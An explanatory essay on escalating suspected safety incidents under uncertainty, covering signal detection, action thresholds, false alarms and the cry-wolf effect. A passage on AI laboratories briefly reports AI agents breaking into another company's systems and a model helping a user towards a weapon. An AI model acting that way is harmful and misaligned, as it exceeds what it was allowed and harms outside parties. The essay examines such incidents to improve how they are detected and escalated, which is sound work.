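# How organisations decide to escalate suspected safety incidents under uncertainty

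## What it means to escalate a suspected incident

Escalating a suspected safety incident means passing it to someone who has the authority to stop the activity or call in more help. This is difficult mostly because the incident is only suspected. A nurse who sees a patient's breathing change, or an engineer who finds a server account that nobody remembers creating, usually can't tell at that moment whether the sign matters. Many such signs have harmless explanations, but a few are the first visible part of an accident, and the person who sees one has to either act on it or ignore it before knowing which it is.

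Aviation, medicine, public health and computer security each have their own vocabulary for suspected incidents, and computer security's is fairly careful. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "event" for anything observable that happens on a computer system and "adverse event" for one with a negative consequence. An incident is an adverse event that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or that breaks or threatens to break a law or a security policy. Somebody has to analyse the adverse event and declare that it meets those criteria. A suspected incident is an adverse event that nobody has yet declared an incident or ruled out as one.

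In the same guidance, "escalation" means adding resources or time, and "elevation" means bringing in a higher level of management. People commonly call both "escalation", which does little harm because the person who can release more staff is often a manager.

Definitions also differ on whether harm must already have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident. The OECD and the EU's AI Act base theirs on harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. An organisation that used a harm-based definition internally would have no term for much of what its staff suspect.

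### Four choices and two errors

Someone who notices a possible sign of an incident can dismiss it as harmless and carry on. They can gather more evidence to confirm whether the problem is real before acting. They can escalate it. Or they can contain it by stopping or isolating the activity to prevent further harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause.

People often combine escalation with investigation and containment. An engineer can disconnect a server and investigate it afterwards, or ring a manager while checks are still running. What a person can do alone depends on whether they hold the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to stop, isolate or restart an activity. A junior employee who can't stop an activity on their own authority must escalate to get it stopped.

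Confirming a suspected incident before acting on it often carries a risk, though it can seem harmless. If the activity continues during the check, then until the check ends, the people exposed to the danger are no safer than if the sign had been dismissed.

A false alarm is a warning given when there is no real problem. Acting on one stops work needlessly and loses some of the goodwill of the people interrupted. A miss is a real problem for which no warning is given. Dismissing a correct warning does the same harm as a miss, but a better detector would help only with the miss.

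The two errors rarely do equal harm. If a needless stop delays work by an hour and a real problem could kill someone, it can be sensible to stop for a sign that is probably harmless. The action threshold is the probability of a real problem above which acting at once does less harm, on average, than not acting. It may be well below one half. This is awkward for the person deciding, because even if they apply a low threshold correctly, most of their stops will prove needless and they will appear to have judged badly.

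The number of false alarms depends on what one takes the alarm to be for. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the example of a smoke detector that goes off because of burnt toast. People call that a false alarm because there was no fire, but the detector worked, since it responds to smoke and there was smoke. The review also describes nuisance alarms, such as one about two converging aircraft when the controller already knows that one of them will turn away in time.

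Two more terms are needed to explain why alarms so often seem unreliable. The base rate is the share of monitored cases in which the problem is real. The predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be real, and it depends as much on the base rate as on how good the detector is. Suppose a detector very rarely makes a mistake, but the problem it is used to detect is rarer still. Nearly every case is harmless, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. If the same detector is used where the problem is common, most of its alarms will be real.

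Low predictive value is normal in some well-run workplaces. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) estimated that, for aircraft en route, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings to US air traffic controllers were unnecessary. ("Unnecessary" is broader than "false", since the estimate drew on whether and when controllers responded.) People who work with alarms like these may come to answer them more slowly or less often (the cry-wolf effect), and this can feel to them like a result of experience.

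### Alarms from machines and concerns from people

A machine raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit that a person set in advance. The rule is the same at any hour, and the machine can log every alarm, so an organisation can later work out how often its alarms were correct.

A concern starts when a person thinks something is wrong, often without a measurement to support it. The person can notice patterns that no one thought to measure, such as three odd readings in one week, all on the night shift. They can also keep quiet. Unspoken concerns leave no record, so nobody can calculate a predictive value for concerns as they can for a smoke detector.

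Organisations need both automated monitors and reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of failures in cloud services that run generative AI, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. This suggests that monitors miss more than a marginal share of incidents, though the analysis covered incidents of every kind in live services, and the share for safety incidents could be quite different.

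The two kinds of warning also overlap. Computer systems produce far more potentially adverse events than people can read, and Nelson and colleagues recommend software that filters them down to a number people can review. That filter dismisses most events before anyone has seen them. The remaining alarms go to someone who has to decide whether to believe them. If that person believes an alarm, it becomes a concern, and it goes further only if somebody speaks up.

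### Where the time goes

The total delay in responding to a suspected incident divides into six intervals. An organisation can be quick in one and very slow in the next, so the total alone is too coarse to be much use. An invented example illustrates this.

At two o'clock on a Monday morning, the temperature in a dairy's pasteuriser drops too low. A sensor sets off an alarm a minute later. The night operator has seen that sensor fail twice this month, so he silences the alarm. At nine the day supervisor checks a second gauge, realises that a batch of milk may not have been heated properly, and tells the quality manager ten minutes later. The manager sends samples to a laboratory and waits two days for the result, while lorries keep delivering the batch to shops. When the result comes back bad, she orders a halt, and the warehouse locks away the remaining milk within fifteen minutes. The shops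 hear about it thirty hours after that.

| Interval | Ends when | In the dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Onset to detection | a device or a person first registers a sign | 1 minute |
| Detection to recognition | someone sees that the sign may mean a serious problem | 7 hours |
| Recognition to report | that person tells someone with the power to act | 10 minutes |
| Report to decision | someone decides what to do | 48 hours |
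| Decision to containment | the activity can do no further harm | 15 minutes |
| Containment to notification | people outside the organisation know | 30 hours |

The whole process took about three and a half days. The dairy's sensor detected the fault within a minute, so a faster one would have saved at most a minute. A more reliable sensor might have saved much of the next seven hours, because the operator would have had less reason to silence it. The longest delay came from the manager waiting for laboratory results to be sure, which seemed sensible. The manager could have held the batch on Monday morning and still sent the samples. The laboratory would have taken just as long, but the milk would have stayed in the warehouse.

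Real cases don't always follow this order. Sometimes an outsider is the first to notice the problem, and sometimes an organisation has to notify the people affected before containing it, because they can protect themselves faster than the organisation can stop it.

Public health regularly uses a similar scheme. Under a target called 7-1-7, health services should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete a set of early responses within seven days of notification. ("Notify" means telling the authorities who can act, so it corresponds roughly to the report in the table.) Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, applied the target to 1,435 health events in Thailand between January 2024 and June 2025. Thai services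 detected 85% of the events on time, notified the authorities of 73% on time and responded to 83% on time, but only half of the events met all three limits.

The pattern was different for the most dangerous diseases, a legal category that includes Ebola and plague. Notification was on time for 95% of these events and response for 99%, but detection for only 71%. Thai law requires staff to report these diseases within three hours and investigate within twelve, which may partly explain why notification and response were so often on time. These deadlines start only once somebody has recognised the disease, so they don't reduce the delay when a patient stays at home. Delayed care-seeking was one of the main bottlenecks in the Thai data.

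In other countries, the delays occur at different stages. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers 41 outbreaks in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Of these, 54% met the time limit for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for early response. Half were detected within six days, but the slowest took 157 days to detect.

One case from Thailand shows why six intervals are better than three. An outbreak of diarrhoea in a camp was recorded as a late detection. Watakulsin and colleagues attribute this to aid workers in the camp using the wrong channels to reach local health staff, so people on the spot had apparently noticed the outbreak. Under 7-1-7, an outbreak counts as detected on the day it first enters some record, so a failure to report an outbreak looks the same as a failure to notice it. The remedy was a protocol for sharing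 data, and more surveillance might not have helped.

Such data probably make detection look better than it is. People generally estimate the date of onset afterwards, and outbreaks that nobody noticed don't appear in the data at all.

### Why waiting is hard to judge

Waiting to escalate a suspected incident usually brings better evidence but also allows more damage. Nelson and colleagues note that the signs of a computer intrusion may be more obvious at a later stage, when the impact may also be much larger. Ruskin and colleagues find the same trade-off in alarm design, where an alarm that goes off later, on firmer evidence, can be more accurate but leaves the operator less time to act.

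How long an organisation can spend checking before it acts depends on how fast the problem is getting worse. A quick check is nearly always worth making when the problem is slow, but when the problem is fast and the check is slow, it is better to contain the problem first. Often nobody knows the speed yet. The engineer with the unexplained account, for example, can't say whether an intruder has been in the system for an hour or since spring.

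Stopping an incident early can also limit what an organisation learns from it. Security teams sometimes steer an intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch them and collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues allow this but warn that the delay can be dangerous, because the intruder may meanwhile gain further access or break into other systems.

CREST's *Factors that affect command decision making*, from a British centre for research on security threats, describes how uncertainty can lead emergency service commanders to put off a decision until more information arrives, and how the wish to avoid regret can lead people to avoid deciding at all. Sometimes that information never arrives. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that an AI company may see its model help a user towards a weapon but never see the result, because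 any harm happens outside the company's systems. In that case, waiting for confirmed harm would gain the company nothing.

To limit delay, an organisation can set a confirmation deadline in advance. If checking hasn't settled the question by then, it treats the problem as real. It can also decide in advance whether the person who wants to stop must show danger or the person who wants to continue must show safety. If nobody has assigned this burden of proof, it will probably fall on whoever wants to stop, because the activity is already running.

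### The question about AI laboratories

Companies that build advanced AI systems now face this decision about their own models. An odd action during a test might come from a fault in the test, a clever and harmless shortcut, or misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developers or users intended. Companies have little experience to guide them. Gomez and colleagues searched for earlier work that had tested criteria for escalating AI incidents on real cases and found none.

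In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but that does not establish which of the six intervals accounted for the delay. The laboratory may have lacked the means to see the signals. Its staff may have seen them and taken them for something ordinary, or understood them and had no clear way to get the work stopped. More monitoring would help with the first problem but do very little for the others, so AI laboratories need to know where their delays occur and whether older industries have already encountered the same ones.

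## How likely must a problem be before acting?

Whether an organisation responded too slowly to a warning depends partly on how much evidence it needed before acting. Carrying on may have been reasonable if the first odd sign meant a one in ten thousand chance of trouble, but it was probably a mistake if the chance was one in ten. Signal detection theory, which began in the 1950s as a theory of electronic signals and spread to psychology and medicine, describes the errors that come with any decision based on ambiguous evidence. Decision analysis adds the consequences of those errors to work out how likely a problem must be before action is justified. The calculation is short, but some of its inputs are usually guesses.

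### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with a test for glaucoma, a disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In its illustration, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A reading of 45 can only come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 can come from either, and measuring it more carefully won't settle which. A graph of how often each reading occurs in each group shows two humps that overlap between 10 and 40.

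Whoever uses the test has to choose a cutoff, called the criterion. Suppose it is 30, so an eye that reads 30 or higher counts as diseased. Some healthy eyes will read 30 or higher, producing false alarms, and some diseased eyes will read below 30 and be missed. Lowering the criterion to 20 catches more of the diseased eyes but also flags the healthy eyes that read between 20 and 30, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Raising the criterion does the opposite, so moving it can't reduce both errors at once.

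Reducing both takes better evidence, meaning humps that overlap less. In signal detection theory the word for this is sensitivity, and Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, describe the distinction between sensitivity and criterion as central to the theory. (Doctors use "sensitivity" differently, for the share of real cases that a test catches, and "specificity" for the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears. The worked examples below use the medical meanings.)

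People can get better evidence from the same material by using it more systematically. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later while rating each image on a checklist of features and seeing a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the share of cancers they found rose from 67% to 80%. Alternatively, they could have kept finding 67% and cut their false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%.

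Without better evidence, an organisation can only choose between missing more real problems and raising more false alarms. With illustrative figures for mammography, Swets and colleagues suppose that following up every woman with at least a 5% chance of cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the limit to 2% raises those figures to 95 and 50. Far more women are healthy than have cancer, so most of the additional follow-ups are false alarms. If 100 women in 10,000 have cancer, the lower limit finds 15 more cancers and alarms 2,970 more healthy women. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a missed cancer and of a false alarm.

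If nobody sets a criterion, people use their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks using ultrasound and eddy currents. The share of uncracked specimens that a technician called cracked ranged from none to almost all. Whether a part passed evidently depended on who inspected it, though differing criteria weren't the only reason, because skill also varied a great deal between bases.

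### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a suspected problem is real, F the loss from a needless stop, and M the loss from a real incident that nobody stops. Assume for now that there is no loss from a justified stop, or from carrying on when the problem is not real.

Stopping is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)F. Carrying on costs *p*M on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

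(1 − *p*)F < *p*M

which rearranges to

*p* > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If an unstopped incident is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%.

Medicine has an equivalent formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the threshold above.

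B is the difference between the outcomes with and without treatment. Strictly, then, M should be the harm that stopping would prevent, which may be less than the incident's total harm. If half the damage has already happened when the warning comes, M falls from 100 to 50 and the threshold rises from 1% to 2%.

The assumption that a justified stop is free matters less when M is much larger than F. If stopping costs F whether or not the problem is real, the threshold becomes F/M, which is 1% instead of 0.99% in the example. When M is only twice F, the same change raises the threshold from a third to a half.

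An organisation can also easily count the same doubt twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of this where doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent. A similar error can occur with a suspected intruder in a computer system. If there is a 5% chance of an intruder, and one intruder in ten does serious damage, an engineer can set *p* at 5% and M at the average damage per intruder, or *p* at 0.5% and M at the full serious damage. Using 0.5% with the average damage counts the one-in-ten chance twice and understates the expected harm by a factor of ten.

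### How many alarms are real

In the formula, *p* is the probability that a problem is real once the alarm has gone off. People often overestimate it because they confuse it with the detector's accuracy. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is real, and a detector catches 99% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real and produce 99 alarms. The other 99,900 are harmless and produce 999 alarms. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, so *p* is about 9%.

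Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made this point about devices that warn drivers of a crash. Software that looks for intruders on computer networks has the same problem. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), typically more than 90% of its alarms are false, and for many systems as many as 99% are.

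An alarm with a 9% predictive value can still justify a stop. With F at 1 and M at 100, the threshold is 1%, so stopping is right even though ten stops in eleven will be needless. If M were only five times F, the threshold would be about 17%, and the same alarm would not justify a stop. This calculation does not cover how people respond after many needless stops, which experiments have examined.

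Base rates and costs can also go into a single test of the evidence. Swets and colleagues give a formula from 1954 which, if correct decisions count as free, requires stopping when a sign is more than

(probability of harmless / probability of real) × (F / M)

times as common in real cases as in harmless ones. In the example this is 999 × 1/100, or about 10. The alarm is 99 times as common in real cases, so it passes easily. If only 1 case in 100,000 were real, the sign would have to be about 1,000 times as common, and the same alarm from the same detector would no longer be enough.

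A criterion that suits one setting can be badly wrong in another. Swets and colleagues found that manufacturers of early HIV tests had used the same cutoffs for groups whose estimated infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people. If each kind of error did the same harm in every group, the likelihood ratio required to call a test positive would have ranged from about 3,000 down to nearly 1. Among company employees, about 0.3% of whom were infected, a person who tested positive on both the screening test and the confirmatory test still had only a 13% chance of being infected.

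### When checking first is worth the delay

So far the choice has been between stopping and carrying on. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of a further test and derived two probability thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

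A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. When disease is very unlikely, even a positive result is probably false. When disease is likely enough, a negative result still leaves too high a chance of disease to withhold treatment. If the test itself is dangerous, it is worth doing over a narrower range of disease probabilities.

The danger of checking a suspected incident first is usually the delay. Suppose the probability of a real problem is 5%, the loss from stopping needlessly (F) is 1, and the loss from ignoring a real problem (M) is 100. The expected loss is 0.95 from stopping now and 5 from ignoring the sign. Suppose also that a check has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and that the activity continues while it runs. If the problem is real, the harm has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible before the result arrives.

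| What goes wrong | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The check clears a real problem | 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 | 0.50 |
| The check finds a real problem too late | 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 100 | 0.23 |
| The check leads to a needless stop | 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 |

Using unrounded figures, the total is about 0.77, so checking first is better than stopping at once. If the chance of irreversible harm is 20%, the loss from late discovery rises to 0.90 and the total to about 1.45, so stopping at once is better. The two options are equally good when that chance is just under 9%.

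The break-even point can also set a deadline for confirming the problem. If the chance of irreversible harm rises by 0.3 percentage points a minute, it reaches the break-even point after about half an hour, so stopping immediately is better than running a check that will take longer than that.

Most of the 0.77 expected loss comes from incidents the check misses. If its sensitivity were 80%, the expected loss from misses alone would be 1.0, more than the 0.95 for stopping. The check would then not be worth relying on, even if it gave an instant result.

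The two thresholds also shift with the danger of delay. With the same costs and the same check, they are roughly as follows.

| Chance that harm becomes irreversible during the check | Ignore below | Stop at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 0.07% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.11% | 1.7% |

When delay is more dangerous, the upper threshold falls a long way, while the lower one barely moves. An organisation then has more reason to stop on a fairly strong suspicion without checking it first, but hardly any more reason to dismiss a weak one.

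These figures rest on several assumptions besides the one that a justified stop is free. The first is that the check uses up only time. The second is that its errors are independent of whatever raised the suspicion, which would be false if, for instance, the check and the original suspicion relied on the same faulty log. The third is that a real problem the check misses does its full harm, although in practice someone might catch it later. The last is that harm is either wholly preventable or wholly irreversible, whereas real damage often builds up gradually.

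The example also assumes that nobody can pause the activity during the check. Often somebody can, as the dairy manager could have held the milk while the laboratory tested it. If pausing during the check costs a tenth as much as a full needless stop, pausing and checking costs about 0.64. This is better than checking while the activity continues if the chance of irreversible harm is above about 2%. Pausing helps unless a short pause costs nearly as much as a long one, as with an aborted rocket launch.

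### Costs that nobody can price

An organisation can use the formula without putting a monetary value on a death or a leak of dangerous information. The formula needs only the ratio of the harm from a missed incident (M) to the harm from a needless stop (F), and Swets and colleagues suggest estimating that ratio when the two can't be estimated separately. The organisation can ask how many needless stops it would accept to prevent one incident. If one manager says 50 and another says 500, their thresholds for stopping are about 2% and 0.2%. These differ by a factor of ten, but both managers should stop if the probability of an incident is 5% and they can't check first.

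Organisations can instead fix the false-alarm rate that people can tolerate, say 10%, and catch as many real problems as possible within it. This avoids an argument about the value of a life, but it still sets a value implicitly, because a stricter limit on false alarms lets more incidents through.

F may also rise as false alarms accumulate, though the formula uses the same F for each one. Swets and colleagues point out that cracks in aircraft wings are so rare that even a moderate criterion tends to produce an unworkable number of false alarms. Stopping on slight evidence seems justified when a missed crack can kill many passengers and a false alarm costs money. But while grounding one sound aircraft is a nuisance, grounding half a fleet may leave an airline unable to operate.

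M raises a different problem, because the threshold uses only its average. Suppose a real incident has a 90% chance of costing 10 and a 10% chance of costing 910. The average is 100, so the threshold is the same as if every incident cost exactly 100. An organisation that could not survive a loss of 910 might reasonably want to stop at a lower probability. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, note that signal detection research has typically ignored this kind of variation, while economists who study it have typically ignored ambiguity in the evidence. They argue for a model that includes both.

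### Base rates that nobody knows

Kaivanto and Steel (2019), discussing how far scientists' values should affect their standards of proof, point out that someone who has decided how bad each kind of error would be still needs a base rate to decide how much evidence to require. For familiar problems, past records can supply one. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, a paper for managers of military and security equipment, suggests making a rough estimate from historical data or intelligence tips before the detector is in use.

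A rough estimate of the base rate may be enough. If M is 100 times F, an alarm from the 99% detector justifies stopping when the base rate is above about 1 in 9,900. Someone who is sure only that the base rate lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 5,000 can therefore act on the alarm without a more precise estimate.

New kinds of incident are harder to judge because there is no record from which to estimate the base rate. If the base rate could be anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the probability of a real incident after an alarm could be anywhere between 50% and 0.1%. At 50% the right response is to stop, and at 0.1% it is to check, provided a check like the one above is available. Dismissing the alarm is wrong in both cases, so the lack of a record may leave an organisation unsure whether to stop, but it is a poor reason to ignore a good detector.

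### Evidence that arrives in stages

A single check is a simplification, since evidence often arrives piece by piece. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential test for this situation in the 1940s. After each new piece of evidence, investigators work out how many times more likely that evidence is if the problem is real than if it isn't, and multiply this ratio into a running product. They conclude that the problem is real if the product passes an upper limit, and that it isn't if the product falls below a lower limit. Otherwise they collect another piece of evidence. For the same error rates, this takes fewer observations on average than a test whose length is fixed in advance.

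Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is real and that an odd reading is ten times as common in real cases as in false alarms. One odd reading raises the probability to about 1%, and a second raises it to about 9%. By the thresholds for a 5% chance of irreversible harm, the first reading calls for a check and the second for an immediate stop. Those thresholds are based on a single check, so they are only a guide for a longer series. The second reading also raises the probability this much only if it is independent of the first, so two odd readings from one broken sensor count as one piece of evidence.

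Checking in stages can make alarms much more likely to be real, but it can also miss more real threats. Cazares gives an invented example of a cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. It flags 90 of these and also 500 harmless items, so 15% of its alarms are real. A second, more expensive scanner examines only the flagged items and passes on 88 real threats and 25 harmless items, so 78% of the remaining alarms are real. But the number of missed threats rises from 10 to 12 because the second scanner wrongly dismisses two. The example leaves out the time the second check takes, which matters little if the cargo is waiting on the ground.

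Wald's basic test also doesn't account for harm that builds up while evidence is collected. If the danger grows with each observation, it makes sense to stop on weaker evidence than the test requires. Air traffic controllers regularly face this problem. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, examine cases in which controllers waited for more information before responding to an alert, and others in which they acted independently of the alert. They conclude that traditional signal detection theory only partly explains such decisions.

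### When different people bear the two costs

F and M often fall on different people, which the formula ignores. An engineer who halts a product launch has to answer for the lost day, while the harm from an unstopped incident may fall on customers or strangers. Suppose the threshold is 1% when the losses to everyone are counted. An engineer who feels all of F but only a tenth of M would set it at about 9%. If a needless stop would also hurt the engineer's reputation, so that F feels ten times as large as it is, the threshold rises to about 50%.

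Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for something like this by weighting the harms of treatment according to the decision-maker's values. They suggest that this may describe real decisions more accurately than the original model. Doctors have seldom used that model, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those they apply in practice. Such a weighting is a legitimate preference for a patient, who bears both the disease and the side effects, but it is much harder to defend when the person choosing the weights is not the person at risk.

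With both distortions, the engineer's expected loss is 0.50 from ignoring a 5% suspicion and 0.55 from running the check, so they are personally better off not checking. Training in probability wouldn't change this, because the engineer has calculated correctly from the losses they face. A manager who wants the check done has to change those losses or give the decision to someone who faces different ones.

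## How false alarms change the response to real ones

People often respond differently to the hundredth alarm than to the first, although the formula for the action threshold gives the same answer for both. After checking ninety-nine alarms and finding nothing, someone may well take longer to respond to the next one, or ignore it. Laboratory experiments have produced this cry-wolf effect many times, mostly with students as the operators, but a study of working air traffic controllers found no sign of it. Much of the difference may depend on whether people can check an alarm themselves and have time to do so.

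### Late answers and missing answers

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, gave people a tracking task and interrupted it with warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings. People responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. In between, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, with few near the average. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that fast responses predominated in that experiment when 39% or more of the warnings were true, and slow ones predominated at 25%.

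Getty and colleagues judged the participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the payments on offer, which suggests that the slow answers were not careless. So few warnings were true that breaking off from the tracking task lost more than it gained.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested whether people answered alarms at all by giving 138 undergraduates a demanding task and sounding alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so when a quarter were true they answered about a quarter. Psychologists call this probability matching. The rest answered either all the alarms or none. Bliss's dissertation on the same experiment, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the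 main task also had a modest effect on how often students responded.

Probability matching feels like a sensible compromise, but it is almost never the best policy. Suppose that a share *p* of alarms is true, that someone answers a share *r* of them, and that nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. With F as the loss from a needless response and M as the loss from ignoring a real problem, the average loss per alarm is

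*r*(1 − *p*)F + (1 − *r*)*p*M.

The expected loss per alarm changes linearly with *r*, the share of alarms answered, so it is always lowest at one end of the range. The person should answer every alarm if *p*, the probability that an alarm is real, is above the action threshold, and none if it is below. Suppose a quarter of alarms are real. If both kinds of error carry a loss of 1, ignoring every alarm gives an expected loss of 0.25 per alarm, while matching (answering a quarter of them) gives about 0.38. If a miss carries a loss of 100 instead, answering every alarm gives 0.75, while matching gives about 19, because a person who matches chooses which alarms to answer more or less at random and so answers only a quarter of the real ones.

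### When people can check

In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students played operators in the control room of a chemical plant. An automatic system inspected containers of the product and showed a red light if it classified one as faulty. The student could send the container for rework or let it pass. At the same time, the student did arithmetic to order supplies. A total of 256 people took part in the four experiments.

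The detector caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones for every group of students. The experimenters changed only how many containers were faulty, so each group got alarms that were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

| Experiment | Participants | Checking an alarm | Main response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Not possible | Ignored most alarms |
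| 2 | 80 | Took about 8 seconds | Checked almost all |
| 3 | 60 | Took about 14 seconds | Checked most |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with a third task to do | Ignored most alarms |

In the first experiment, the students with the least reliable alarms answered only about 16% of them. Among the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly everything. The group averages looked like probability matching, but they combined people who behaved quite differently. Most participants in the experiment took an all-or-nothing approach, whereas Bliss and colleagues had found it in only about a tenth of theirs. It therefore isn't clear how common matching is.

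Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, which puts the action threshold at a 50% chance that the alarm is real. Those who ignored unreliable alarms therefore made the right choice for their score. Manzey and colleagues note that this choice was not rational for safety, and the same habit would be dangerous in a plant where a missed fault could injure someone.

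The second experiment let students open an image of the container that always showed its true state. This nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked nearly all of them, and no student ignored more than 90% of them. That group made the right decision after 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the group whose alarms were true 70% of the time. The less reliable alarm led to better decisions because students who distrusted it checked the image, while students with the more reliable alarm often acted without checking.

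Students also treated the two errors differently, although both counted equally in the scoring. When 90% of alarms were true, they commonly accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but when 10% were true, they would not accept the same risk of letting a faulty one through. The story about a chemical plant may have made letting a faulty container through feel worse than its effect on their score. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find a mistake easier to bear if they made it by following the alarm.

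In the third experiment, nearly doubling the time needed to check an alarm reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task, opening and closing coolant valves in the right order, had more effect. Three of the 12 students with the least reliable alarms then ignored more than 90% of them. Students whose alarms were true 70% of the time mostly acted on them without checking. Checking was still the most common response among those whose alarms were true 30% of the time. The students could still have checked any alarm, so access to the evidence is only a partial protection when people are busy.

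### When the alarm is silent

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found that participants only partly adjusted to how informative a warning was and kept responding to uninformative ones. The results suggested that trust in a warning system consists of compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is not checking when it is silent. For example, a night guard complies with an alarm by going to the door whenever it rings, and relies on it by skipping a patrol because it hasn't rung.

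One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and misses to weaken reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to hold a drifting target steady while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Over 80 trials, one group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. A third group had a perfect alarm, and a fourth had no alarm.

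The students whose alarm missed failures answered it every time it sounded. They also watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures it had missed, so misses reduced their reliance without reducing their compliance. False alarms affected both. Students in the false-alarm group were worse than those in the miss group at telling real failures from harmless readings. They also tracked less accurately than the group with the perfect alarm, even in the seconds before any alarm sounded. They had apparently begun to watch the gauge when the alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure.

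Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. However, each group had only about eight people, and the difference in tracking between the alarm prone to false alarms and the one prone to misses was not statistically significant. Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms reduced trust in green lights, though their experiments were not designed to detect this effect. Their students trusted a green light according to how often green lights had been right, however many false alarms the red light gave. This reliance was fragile. When the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, the share of green lights that students checked rose from almost none to about 40%, but it rose only to about 9% when they also had a third task to do.

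Wickens and Colcombe (2007) came closer to defending false alarms in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while an imperfect alert warned them of conflicting traffic. Lowering the alert's threshold made the pilots comply less, as expected, but their tracking improved, apparently because they felt less need to watch the traffic when the alert was silent. Wickens and Colcombe judged that about four false alarms per miss were justified. Their results may differ from Dixon's partly because their alert was less of a nuisance. It sounded in 58 of 80 cases and was right 72% of the time, while Dixon's sounded in 72 of 80 and was right 56% of the time.

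### Air traffic controllers at work

In 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked its researchers to examine the alerts on air traffic controllers' radar displays. According to UXPA Magazine's *Safer Skies*, the request followed a series of accidents and incidents in which controllers seemed not to have seen or heard an alert, or did not respond in time. Frequent false alerts were an obvious possible cause.

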